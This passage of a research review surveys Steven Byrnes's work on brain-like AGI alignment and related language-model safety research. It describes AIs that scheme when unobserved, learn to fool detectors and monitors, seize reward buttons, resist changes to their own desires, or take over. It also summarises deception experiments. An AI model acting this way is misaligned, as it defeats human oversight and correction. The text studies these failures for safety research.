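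Silver had discussed this kind of problem on DeepMind's podcast, using the well-known story of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. He suggested that an AI with his reward scheme would notice people's distress and change course, though he said making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes answers that the AI could also make people signal more happiness by threatening them or altering their brains. As he understands the scheme, the network might choose how much weight to give each of 100 measurements. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every combination of weights would lead to dangerous behavior.

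Byrnes's examples are most convincing for an AI that can overpower its user. If a weaker AI puts a user's step counter on a paint shaker to raise the count, a user who finds out can correct the AI by the same trial and error that Byrnes expects to work well at first.

*Reward button alignment* (2025) considers a much simpler scheme. Programmers connect the reward to a button on the wall and tell the AI that they will press it if the AI does what they ask. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would want them to press it, much as an addict wants a drug. One reader of the post doubted this, because addicts often wish they could stop wanting the drug. Byrnes attributes such wishes to people's other drives, which the programmers would have to remove from the AI beforehand.

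The AI might then do excellent work on any task that people could check, but it would probably take control of the reward button if it could. It wouldn't necessarily break open the wall and connect the wires, because it would have learned to want the button pressed rather than an electrical signal. But if it ever tried connecting the wires, it would get the reward and want to do it again.

Another idea, which Byrnes discusses in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), is to train a network on many examples of good and bad behavior and use its ratings as the reward. An AI that can fool the people who label the examples can also fool a network trained on their labels, and such networks give strange answers about situations unlike their examples. Programmers could penalize the AI for entering unfamiliar situations, but then it could not come up with new ideas. Byrnes expects a good reward function to look like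 ordinary, readable code. He guesses that the human genome specifies compassion and norm-following in the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code.

A reader who knew statistics suggested a less drastic precaution. The reward function would estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, for example, five standard deviations from its rating, so that the AI would investigate a strange plan cautiously before trying it. This would help with obviously unfamiliar plans but do little about the hidden toys, because a reward function that measures only the floor would rate the room tidy with little uncertainty.

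### The boat and the beacon

After one catch and one escape, the robot still scores hiding toys at −1.75. If its programmers froze that score, the robot would go on disliking hiding toys. Byrnes explores this kind of remedy in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He distinguishes between learning facts and acquiring desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change what someone wants, but enjoying a new activity makes them want to do it again. An AGI has to keep learning facts, but programmers could stop or limit the changes to its desires.

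In June 2026 Byrnes added an analogy to the post, in which the AI's desires are a boat and the reward function is a radio beacon that the crew can steer toward. The beacon stands on rocks, so the boat will be wrecked if the crew keeps steering toward it. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, where the AI's desires come to match the reward function so closely that the AI exploits the function's errors. If the crew stops steering before the boat reaches the rocks, the boat drifts. This is under-sculpting, and it causes two problems.

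The programmers don't know exactly what score they are freezing. It would be −4.5 if they froze it after the robot's first attempt and +0.13 after its tenth. Byrnes considers this uncertainty the smaller problem.

A bigger problem is that an AI's concepts change as it learns. Suppose a family with a household robot buys a sofa with a toy drawer underneath. Putting toys in the drawer resembles hiding them in some ways and tidying them in others. If the robot's desires are fixed, it can't learn from its owner's reaction which resemblance matters. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants to be helpful and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Talking her out of her faith fits some of what people mean by "helpful" but conflicts with the rest. New technology will produce stranger cases, and Byrnes calls the challenge of handling them concept extrapolation.

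An AI might also stop its training from changing its desires. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AI that understood its training could likewise avoid experiences that would change what it wants. It could also edit its code. Preserving its desires in these ways would be good for its programmers if they liked those desires, but bad if they hoped to correct them.

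One reader thought the two terms misleadingly suggest a safe middle course, when an AI could have both problems at once. Byrnes doesn't think stopping all updates at a well-chosen moment would work either, because the AI may learn the bad desire first. People show annoyance when they catch someone misleading them, so an AI may learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to avoid misleading anyone. He is more interested in preventing particular updates in particular situations.

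### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to illustrate how he thinks human compassion works. An all-powerful being offers him a button that will save 100,000 people from HIV but put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of one distant alien, and he presses it. Each day the being offers a worse trade, until the button would get his wife a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens. He refuses, even though no human would ever have known about the aliens' deaths.

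An AI with a behaviorist reward function would have no reason to refuse the deal, because nothing it could observe would count against it. Byrnes has a reason to refuse, because thinking about the aliens' suffering immediately feels bad. His brain learned whom to feel compassion toward from people who were physically present. In his account of social drives, the brain stops updating that compassion when people are absent, so it doesn't learn that harming distant strangers goes unpunished.

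Programmers could try something similar with the robot. A detector inside its network would take away 10 points whenever the robot was planning to hide toys, whether or not its owner was watching. Hiding toys unseen would then also score −9, and the escapes in the table would no longer lead the robot to like hiding toys.

But a reader of Byrnes's post on scheming pointed out that an AI might learn to produce the internal signs of sincerity that the detector looks for, and then again follow the rules only when it couldn't get away with breaking them. In the robot's formula, q would become the chance that either the owner or the detector catches the robot. Byrnes partly agreed, and said he still had to work out how and whether his pessimistic argument fails for non-behaviorist rewards. He considers these rewards necessary for a safe brain-like AGI but not sufficient. Curiosity, for example,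 is non-behaviorist because it depends on what the agent already knows and expects, but he thinks it makes alignment harder.

Another reader doubted that people are as kind as the story of the aliens suggests, and guessed that at least 1% to 5% would keep pressing the button. Byrnes agreed, but for his purposes it is enough that some people would stop.

### Plan 1: plant a desire

Byrnes has sketched two possible solutions. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) describes one of them, which he calls Plan Type 1. Programmers look inside an AI that already understands the world and find the pattern of activity that represents some concept, such as human flourishing. They then edit the AI's critic so that this concept has very high valence, which makes the AI want it. Finally, they turn off further changes to the AI's desires, or limit them so that this desire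 can't fade and no other can become as strong.

One worry is that the AI would trick itself into believing that people were flourishing. Byrnes replies that the AI would judge that plan by its current desires and reject it. He says that if he loved the moon and a villain threatened to blow it up, he wouldn't make himself believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to his ceiling. A reader answered that people deceive themselves like this all the time. The programmers might also pick the wrong pattern, such as one that represents a person saying the words "human flourishing".

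Byrnes mainly doubts that the plan is compatible with continual learning. Under the plan, steering of the AI stops early, and the planted concept must then keep its meaning while the AI discovers new things, invents technology and changes how it thinks. He has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023.

He also suspects that people underestimate the difficulty. When people ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, they imagine it and notice how they feel. Their answer seems right to them because it comes from their own values. An AI without human drives has no such feelings to consult and would have to rely on how closely the future matched its old concept of human flourishing, so it might make mistakes that seem obvious to us.

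A reader disagreed, arguing that an AI could also think further about a hard case, and that language models already reason well about unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes had written that such questions are more familiar than they seem, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. But he told the reader that he might have been thinking about the illusion wrongly and might write a follow-up.

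The problem would disappear if programmers could plant a concept so precise that no discovery could make it ambiguous. Byrnes doesn't consider this hopeless, but the concept would also have to be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and useful for protecting the world from other AIs. He doesn't know of any concept that meets all three conditions.

### Plan 2: build in social drives

Plan Type 2 changes the AI's desires indirectly, through the reward function that produces them. Programmers would give the AI something like human social drives, because at least a few people with those drives turn out wise and kind. Byrnes spent four months of 2026 on this plan and published the results as *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The notes return to the developers who don't know what reward function to use, and assume that these developers' AGI is already ruthless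 and that others will build one within a year or two.

Steven Byrnes would include sympathy reward and approval reward, and leave out the drives that make people pick fights and enjoy their enemies' suffering. Sympathy reward is not enough by itself, since an AI that cared only about people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval reward could counteract this by making the AI proud to respect what people want.

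In the notes, Byrnes imagines an optimist and a pessimist arguing about whether the balance could last. The optimist argues that very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some range in between must have a useful effect without taking over. The pessimist agrees that this is likely but says that nobody knows where the range is, and that it could be so narrow that a team would miss it.

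Byrnes's biggest concern in *My AGI safety research* is that human drives may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a society where no one is much more powerful than everyone else. These conditions might have to hold for as long as the AI runs, and he doubts developers could arrange that.

In the notes, Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might be so sure its lies would work that it never had such a thought, like the robot when q is close to zero. But Byrnes also worries about getting caught in lies that nobody would mind, while he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in being honest and correct matters more to him than fear of exposure. People also try to be worthy of Jesus or a cartoon character, whose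 opinion they can't manipulate. He now thinks such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

The design of the reward function depends on how the AI comes to take pride in honesty. Byrnes illustrates two routes with Bob, who is proud to be a wine connoisseur. Bob may have taken up wine because people he admires love it. An AI that learned honesty this way would be learning to win approval, and it would soon discover that seeming honest works as well as being honest. Or Bob may have first loved the taste, then come to admire others who share his passion and felt proud to be like them. Byrnes prefers this route for an AI. He would make confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, and hopes that the AI would come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. His evidence is mostly introspection, since he believes this is how he became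 so scrupulous, and he remains unsure about part of the mechanism.

To build such an AI, programmers would have to find its concepts of human emotions and connect them to the reward function. They would also have to make the AI use those concepts when it thinks about people, perhaps by rewarding it for paying attention to faces and voices. It could develop sympathy by watching videos and a wish for approval by talking with people, and the programmers could choose whose approval counts. Keeping the emotion concepts accurate raises the same dilemma as the boat. The AI might learn to game the labels if programmers kept updating them, but the labels might lose their meaning if programmers stopped.

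Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would study how the world could protect itself from a misaligned superintelligence, and would explain the options to people. He prefers this to an obedient assistant, which he expects would tell people what they wanted to hear. It also seems safer to him than an AI that acts on its own conclusions. But he writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail. He doubts people would believe the AI's warnings firmly enough to act on them, even if it were honest and right.

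### A field with few experiments

In December 2025 Byrnes called for a field of reward function design. He argued that reinforcement learning researchers have always cared much more about how to maximize a reward than about what to reward. They have a few ideas, including curiosity, extra rewards for intermediate steps, and methods that infer a reward from a person's behavior, but he wants dozens more.

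The companion post, *Reward function design*, summarizes Byrnes's thinking. A reader of the post pointed to a very different proposal, which mathematically transforms a goal so that an AI can pursue it usefully and still let people shut it down. This method works only if the AI optimizes its reward and chooses actions by their consequences, so it depends on the close match between desires and reward that Byrnes tries to avoid.

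Byrnes's goals for 2026 included writing pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, finding ways to test parts of them in advance, and possibly proving that no solution exists. The notes on social drives are the main result so far. They narrow down the kind of AI he would aim for and list what it would need, but much of that list is still open questions.

Nobody seems to have trained even a small agent with sympathy and approval rewards like those Byrnes describes, though in 2022 three volunteers began to simulate learning from innate social cues in a toy world. The best-known experiments with non-behaviorist rewards concern curiosity. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* gives points so rarely that ordinary agents hardly ever scored. Agents did far better once researchers also rewarded them for reaching situations they hadn't seen before. These experiments show that a reward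 based on an agent's internal state can greatly change its behavior, but not that such a reward can make the agent kind.

A reader of the post on scheming proposed a more direct test. Researchers would give a small agent access to information it isn't supposed to use, like a programmer who sometimes sees the tests in advance. They would then try many reward functions, including some that penalize patterns of thought that tend to accompany cheating, and record which agents learn to cheat quickly, slowly or never. The test would need few resources and could show whether an agent learns to disguise its thoughts from a detector, but not what a much more intelligent agent would do.

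### Would training produce a single ruthless aim?

Some critics think the problem is less severe because reinforcement learning doesn't make an agent pursue reward. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* calls the belief that it does a meme, and says this belief led its author to spend thousands of hours proving theorems about AIs that seek power. Shard theory, a related view, holds that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led up to it. Training would then leave an agent with many partial values, each active in certain situations. The robot might come to like clear floors, speed and its owner's company, without caring about points.

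Byrnes agrees with part of this. His argument about scheming doesn't depend on the AI wanting reward for its own sake, since an AI that sincerely wanted to write a good paper would also benefit from an outside ally. He thinks people have mixed motives too, and Plan 2 requires an AI to have them. But he expects learning to keep shifting an AI's desires toward whatever the reward function favors, so a good initial mixture might not last.

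A commenter on the post about sculpting explained how long-term goals might override the other values in such a mixture. Someone whose quickest way to work is through a foul-smelling passage can put on a mask. Her dislike of the smell gives her no reason to avoid the mask, because it is an immediate reaction to smells. If an AI's dislike of deception were also only an immediate reaction, the AI could find a plan that deceived people without triggering it.

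Byrnes is more hopeful than this commenter. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all her intelligence to be one and doesn't look for loopholes. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could have preferences like this alongside its long-term goals. This is one reason he considers the alignment problem less hopeless than some other pessimists do. Another reason is that programmers will write the AI's reward function directly, whereas evolution could influence people's desires only indirectly, by selecting the drives that shape them.

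Recent theoretical work gives each side some support. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning, but argues that the same is true of several related goals. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favors an AI that thinks about reward over one that earns it by habit. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety makes it dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability increases the variety required by roughly the same factor. A brain-like AGI that kept learning on the job would face extremely varied tasks, so the result would favor Byrnes's view if it also holds for real agents.

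## What carries over between language-model safety and brain-like AGI safety

Researchers run thousands of experiments on language models. If their findings also apply to brain-like AGI, its safety is less neglected than it looks with only three people working on it. If even 5% of what 600 language-model researchers learn carries over, that equals the work of 30 more people, enough to remove most of brain-like AGI safety's advantage in the skeptic's calculation. Transfer also matters in the other direction, because if language models reach AGI first, research on brain-like AGI will help mainly to the extent that it applies to them too.

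### Copying people and wanting things

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects little to carry over, mainly because training turns what a language model observes directly into what it does. If the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" there. In a person, observations change predictions, while actions are commands to the person's muscles. He thinks people copy others only when they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from rewards. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, and avoid it if someone she despises does.

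Suppose a brain-like AGI without social drives watches a man wait in line and get ice cream. It learns that waiting in line leads to ice cream, and it will do the same if it wants ice cream and sees no quicker way. But watching him doesn't make it feel that cutting in line is wrong. A person watching the same man might feel sorry for him or want to fit in, and Byrnes thinks such reactions make it hard for people to imagine a mind that only learns facts from watching others.

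A friendly sentence is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions when it comes from a brain-like AGI than when it comes from a language model. People who write kind things are seldom preparing a betrayal, and a language model copies both the kind words and the behavior that usually goes with them. A brain-like AGI would write the same sentence because it expected to gain something. In 2025, Byrnes agreed with most alignment researchers that chatbots were probably not secretly plotting, but he thinks their friendliness is almost no evidence about how brain-like AGI would behave.

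He also thinks later training can erode this protection. Suppose that after learning from text, 50% of a model's replies are sincerely nice, 1% are nice only until an opportunity for betrayal comes up, and 49% are rude or incoherent. Training on human ratings removes the rude and incoherent replies. The ratings don't distinguish between the other two kinds, so the ratio of sincere to insincere replies stays at 50 to 1, or about 98% to 2%. RLVR then rewards whatever succeeds, and Byrnes expects the insincere share to grow. A brain-like AGI would have no sincere share to begin with unless its reward function produced one.

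How much this matters depends on how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. Byrnes guesses 99%. In an example he calls somewhat made up, a model's chance of writing a correct proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after training on text, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after RLVR. Counted in powers of ten, text accounts for 47 of the 49.5, or 95%, which leaves about 5% for later training rather than the 1% his guess implies. Counting this way also favors text, because it gives little weight to the last two steps, which turn a model that almost always fails into a useful one. A small change in the weights might also greatly change what a model uses its skills for, even if it barely affects the skills themselves.

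### Whether a pure imitator would be safe

The contrast is sharpest for an AI that only imitates humans. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that such an AI would very probably not cause human extinction, however advanced it became. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, which its training discourages.

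This argument is informal, not a proof, so Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections to it. One, which they take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an imitator needs some part that decides what to pay attention to. That part would have the goal of predicting accurately, and could best achieve it by seizing the world's resources.

Cohen and Hutter reply that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and that this part has only ever affected the computation it belongs to. To plan a takeover, it would need a model of how its choices change the outside world, but it has never seen them do so. A simpler model, in which its choices affect only the current computation, explains its experience just as well, so it has no reason to take the more complicated model seriously.

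The argument is persuasive for a system that imitates one person in ordinary circumstances. It is less persuasive for a million fast copies working together, because there are no examples of people in that position. It covers the first stage of a language model's training but not the reinforcement learning that follows, and it doesn't cover brain-like AGI. Cohen and Hutter themselves say that some other kinds of AI are worth worrying about.

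Imitation also carries a risk, because the internet is full of stories about AIs that turn on people. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the concern that models trained on such stories will behave like the AIs in them. A brain-like AGI could read the same stories without being inclined to imitate those AIs, though it might pick up useful ideas.

### The exchange with Pope and Belrose

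In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Much of their case is that developers can read and change every weight, choose everything the model sees, and reset it to repeat an experiment exactly.

Byrnes found many of these points plausible for future AI trained much like current language models. He asked Pope and Belrose to state clearly that they would disavow the essay if the most powerful AI turned out to be a different kind. He was concerned because some engineers were already trying to build other kinds of AI, and he thought they were reading the essay as confirmation that their own work was safe.

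One argument was that an AI couldn't keep a secret plan to kill people, because training would repurpose the circuits behind the plan for something more useful. Byrnes answered that a person can have a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain erasing it. He guesses that temporal-difference learning, which adjusts desires, is much cruder than gradient descent, which adjusts every weight of a language model to reduce its errors.

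Pope and Belrose were also struck that most children grow up fairly kind, although parents have only crude tools such as praise and punishment. They argue that developers, who have much better tools, should do better. Byrnes gives evolution, not parents, most of the credit for children's kindness. He adds that ratings from adults capture adult preferences, which are quite different from the drives that helped form them. An adult's sense of humor, for example, looks nothing like the innate circuit that he thinks produces laughter. Good results from human ratings therefore don't show that anyone knows how to write the drives.

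### Behavioral tests

Developers of language models usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. The test results stay valid because users get the model that was tested. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning after release. In testing, it refuses to write malware. After release, users it refuses often reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually learns to give in, even though nobody has attacked it, and six months later the test results no longer describe how it behaves.

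It is debatable how long experimental results on a brain-like AGI stay valid. Byrnes had written that once such an AGI read the morning newspaper, every earlier experiment on it would be open to question. A commenter objected that someone who had studied him closely for a year could still predict him well after he read the newspaper. Byrnes agreed about the newspaper but thought years of change were the right comparison. He expects companies to want AIs that can master any job, like a startup founder who must keep learning new things.

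Experiments on language models show that even a narrow update can change behavior on unrelated tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, and when asked for quick ways to get money, the model first suggested robbing a bank. Screening the training data may not prevent such effects. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans described training data about someone's preferences, such as a favorite soup and composer, that would have passed a very thorough audit. The model began identifying as Adolf Hitler after inferring that the preferences were his.

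How much learning undermines tests depends on where it is stored. People can read a file of notes and delete a bad one, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from the weights. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a June 2026 series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, examines both kinds of system. Notes also make testing harder. One of the posts, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, points out that testers would have to invent months of believable memories to learn how an experienced agent behaves. They could instead test the agent at intervals while it works, at considerable cost.

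A brain-like AGI would be harder still to test, because it could change its own weights just by thinking. Researchers often worry that a language model with frozen weights will behave badly in situations unlike its training. That would be less of a concern with a brain-like AGI, which would get a reward or penalty for whatever it did in a new situation and adjust at once. Byrnes sees two exceptions: irreversible actions, which would include a takeover, and experiences that the AI deliberately avoids.

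### Interpretability

Researchers could also look inside an assistant to see whether the features that produce its refusals are still there. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine rebuilds itself. If researchers had identified 50 such features, a program could check them after every batch of updates and might detect decay before the behavior changed. But current methods describe a fixed network, so researchers would need new ones to establish that a feature still has the same role after a million updates.

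Interpretability seems the most likely of the language-model safety tools to carry over, because both of Byrnes's plans depend on finding certain concepts inside the AI. A method for tracking a concept through months of changes in a language model would also help programmers track those concepts as a brain-like AGI learns.

A brain-like AGI might be easier to interpret than a language model in one respect. Its code would separate its predictions from its preferences, while a language model has no obvious place where its preferences are stored. Researchers would know where to find the scores that the critic assigns to thoughts, but they would still have to work out which thought each score belonged to.

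### Training on written principles

Companies also train language models to follow written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. This works fairly well. On Byrnes's account, that is because the model has already learned from text how principled people write and act, so further training only has to favor that behavior over others. But a brain-like AGI could understand every sentence of a constitution without wanting to follow it.

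Programmers could have another AI rate a brain-like AGI's behavior against a constitution and use the ratings as its reward. But Byrnes expects this behaviorist reward to teach the AGI to avoid getting caught misbehaving. He also thinks ratings work for language models because developers apply them gently, penalizing the model for moving too far from the original. If developers train harder on the ratings, the model exploits loopholes in them and prints something like "bean bean bean", which is useless but harmless. A brain-like AGI would need strong rewards to become competent at all, so a loophole in its reward could produce a capable agent with strange goals.

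Continual learning weakens written principles in language models too, because the weights that store those principles keep changing as the model works. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people paid by the billable hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time. It suggests that developers might give a model a little character training every day before it goes back to work.

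An agent might notice that its principles conflict, decide that helpfulness matters more than honesty, and store that conclusion permanently. In its constitution, Anthropic encourages Claude to reflect on its values, hoping that Claude will come to endorse them. A brain-like AGI whose concepts kept changing would raise the same kind of question about how reflection changes an agent's values, so research on that question could help with both kinds of AI.

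### Oversight by other models

Developers hope to use AIs they trust to supervise stronger AIs they don't trust. Byrnes has three objections to doing this with brain-like AGI. One is that he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy, so there would be no supervisor to start with.

He also doubts that spot checks would save much work. Suppose an AI has spent six months planning a company, and a supervisor reviews one decision in a thousand. Each decision depends on what the AI learned during those months, so the supervisor would have to learn most of it too to judge even one. That would be almost as much work as redoing the project. His view seems too pessimistic about results that anyone can verify, such as a proof or a working program, but few of a founder's decisions can be checked that way.

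His last objection is that a supervisor who did learn everything might change for the same reasons as the AI it was supervising.

Language models that learn on the job would create a related problem. If an agent sees its monitor's ratings and learns from them, it is practicing getting past the monitor. Developers could keep the ratings from the agent, or discard whatever it learns from actions the monitor rejects. Continual learning might also help the monitor if the agent stores its memories in plain language, because the monitor could then see what the agent knows as well as what it is doing.

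### The case for more transfer

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that his picture of language models as imitators might stop being true if companies used enough reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and that people should then worry more about scheming. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning makes language models better stand-ins for a brain-like AGI. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* argued that companies were already investing heavily in varied training environments, and that Anthropic had made Claude 4 cheat significantly less than Claude 3.7. Byrnes replied that developers can correct cheating they can see, but he is concerned about an AI that behaves well until it is too late to correct it.

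Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks that interpretability, training on human ratings, and control (limiting the harm an AI can do even if it has bad aims) could all transfer straightforwardly to brain-like AGI. He expects developers of a new kind of AI to use language models as a component. Another commenter hoped that developers would add the dangerous abilities one at a time, so that researchers could practice on systems that had most of them. But the commenter found the final step scary, because methods that had worked until then would be especially likely to fail.

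One experiment tests a calculation similar to the one in the example of the robot that hides toys. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, researchers trained several Llama 3 models on simulated human preferences that took a lie detector's findings into account. The models became honest if the detector caught most lies and deceptive if it missed many. Models that learned by trying out their own answers, through reinforcement learning, were less honest than those that learned from a fixed set.

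That result supports Byrnes's claim that imperfect punishment can teach deception. It also supports his critics, because a sufficiently good detector made the models honest. A follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, extended the tests to models with 0.6 billion to 405 billion parameters. It used the detector only to label the examples, which makes a model less likely to learn to disguise its internal activity.

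A second experiment shows that new information can change behavior. *Propensities Please* (2026) started with GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained partly by reinforcement learning. The researchers took a version fine-tuned to seek reward and tested its honesty with and without monitoring. They then taught it chosen facts by training it further on synthetic documents. Its rate of misaligned actions without monitoring rose from 9% to 33%, although the instructions never told it to pursue a particular goal. It did not generally do worse on unrelated alignment tests.

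The training was fragile, and the researchers had to average over several runs. They also started with a model deliberately made to seek reward, so the result doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning produces such models. But it does suggest that an AI can pass a test, learn something new and then act on a motive it already had, and a brain-like AGI would learn new things all the time.

The broader evidence on scheming in language models is weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) made seven assessments of studies on strategic deception, rating the evidence "weakly plausible" in four cases, speculative in two and weakly implausible in one. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some apparent misalignment to models' tendency to please the people testing them. If that is right, a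 model may be imitating the misaligned AI that researchers seem to expect, which would reveal little about an AI that schemes because scheming helps it achieve its goals.

### Training a model to treat others like itself

Some researchers have tried to apply ideas from neuroscience to language models. Brain scans suggest that a region involved in empathy responds more similarly to self and others in unusually altruistic people than in most people. People with psychopathic traits show less of this overlap when they see pain. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tried to create a similar overlap in language models to make them more honest, in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024).

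They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. One says that you want to steal an item and asks which room you would suggest to yourself. The other says that Bob wants to steal it and asks which room you would suggest to Bob. A program runs the model on both prompts and records the activity at one layer, A. Training then reduces

loss = average of (A_self − A_other)²

This formula does not reward honest answers. But a model advising itself would name the room with the valuable item, so if it processes Bob's question in the same way, it should answer Bob truthfully.

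In the main test, a burglar named Bob asks the model which of two rooms holds the expensive item, which the model also wants. Pointing Bob to the other room counts as deception. The table gives the share of deceptive answers in this test and in two scenarios less like the training prompts.

| | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
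| Burglar, with a request to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Escape room, before and after | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| Treasure hunt, before and after | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |

The effect is large, and training all three models five times took only about 65 minutes on one chip. The training slightly reduced the general ability of the two larger models. The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When a model and Bob had seen an object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always correctly identified where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time.

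Mistral's result in the treasure hunt shows that a model doesn't always apply what it learned to a new story. The main test also can't distinguish a change of motive from a new habit of naming a certain room. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns of a similar problem with models trained to lie, which may have learned only a simple reflex. A model can also become more honest without becoming kinder to the people its honesty affects, as when it helps a burglar find the valuables.

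Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on a small reinforcement learner, which is closer to what Byrnes studies. Two simulated agents try to reach a goal, but only the first knows which of two landmarks is the goal, so the second follows it. The first earns extra reward when the second is near the wrong landmark, so it learns to lead the second there. Agents trained for overlap were significantly less deceptive. Their training included no human text, so they could not have copied their honesty from people.

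If Byrnes is right that brains would unlearn empathy without a special mechanism to protect it, the overlap might not last. A model that kept learning and gained by deceiving Bob would have a reason to separate Bob's case from its own. In an online discussion of the method, one critic suggested that a reflective AGI might notice the effect and deliberately undo it. A defender answered that the method at least doesn't reward outward behavior, a condition Byrnes also considers essential. Tests by independent teams, especially on models that keep learning, would be more informative than more burglar scenarios, but such tests are hard to find.

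### A middle position

Seth Herd works between the two fields. He is a research fellow at the Astera Institute and spent about 23 years modeling how brains produce complex thought. He compares current language models to people who can't remember their own experiences and can barely plan or control themselves, and he expects developers to add these missing abilities. In a June 2026 overview of his research, he gave a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI capable of taking over the world will be a language model with lasting memory, planning and the ability to notice its own mistakes.

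Herd tries to predict how such a system will work and find ways its alignment could fail. He expects developers to use current methods plus a few additions. For example, a separate copy of the model could review each plan before the agent acts on it, and the agent's software could keep reminding it of its instructions. He favors an AI whose central goal is to follow instructions, because people could then tell it to help them correct its faults. He worries most that memory and reflection will change what the AI wants after its developers have finished testing it.

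His forecasts have a mixed record. In 2023 he expected programs built around language models, such as AutoGPT, to add memory and planning fairly soon. These programs did not quickly become useful, but he was right that step-by-step reasoning would become important. Coding agents now keep notes and lists of plans, so researchers can begin to study some of the effects he worries about.

Herd thinks a more brain-like AI, trained almost entirely by rewards, could plausibly overtake these systems. He also thinks much of Byrnes's analysis applies to language models that get more reinforcement learning and direct their own learning. But he expects most other kinds of AGI to be much harder to align than extended language models, partly because they would not think in readable English.

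## Who does this work and how other researchers judge it

Herd mostly studies language models with added parts, which leaves Byrnes as the only researcher either headcount names under brain-like AGI safety. Byrnes is a physicist by training, with a doctorate from Berkeley, and worked at Draper, a nonprofit engineering laboratory, from 2015 to 2021. As a hobby, he spent four years checking whether cold fusion might be real, wrote 29 blog posts about it, and concluded that it isn't real.

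Byrnes took up AGI safety as his next hobby. In the podcast interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he told Liron Shapira that in about 2019 he heard Jeff Hawkins describe the cortex as one big learning algorithm. Hawkins said he was close to understanding it and would use it to build AGI. Nobody in AGI safety seemed to be asking what would follow if Hawkins was right, so Byrnes began teaching himself neuroscience. He also told Shapira that he hates managing and mentoring people and is bad at both, which may be one reason the field has stayed small.

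Friends and blog readers check most of this work. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes credits Herd with catching a critical mistake in a draft of the posts on social drives, and says he then rethought and completely rewrote them. A skeptical reader's questions in comment threads led Byrnes to write the post about the reward button. He also thanks half a dozen other people for ideas and criticism, including Adam Marblestone, who runs the nonprofit Convergent Research.

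A few groups do related work. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of four full-time researchers study "human inductive biases", partly with money from Google DeepMind. They hope to learn how people become trustworthy and open to correction, so that AI can learn it too. Counting them would bring the total to between five and nine, though Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Arb lists the company AE Studio separately, under the search for good alignment ideas that others have overlooked. AE Studio builds prototypes for theorists who lack engineers and looks for methods that make an AI both safer and more capable. Michael Vaiana, who is listed there, helped train language models to treat others like themselves.

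The same entry names Gunnar Zarncke, who started Aintelope, a volunteer project to simulate agents that learn from innate social cues. Herd also advises Aether, a group with three full-time researchers. Two of them worked on the June 2026 series about continual learning in language models.

### A billion dollars to build one

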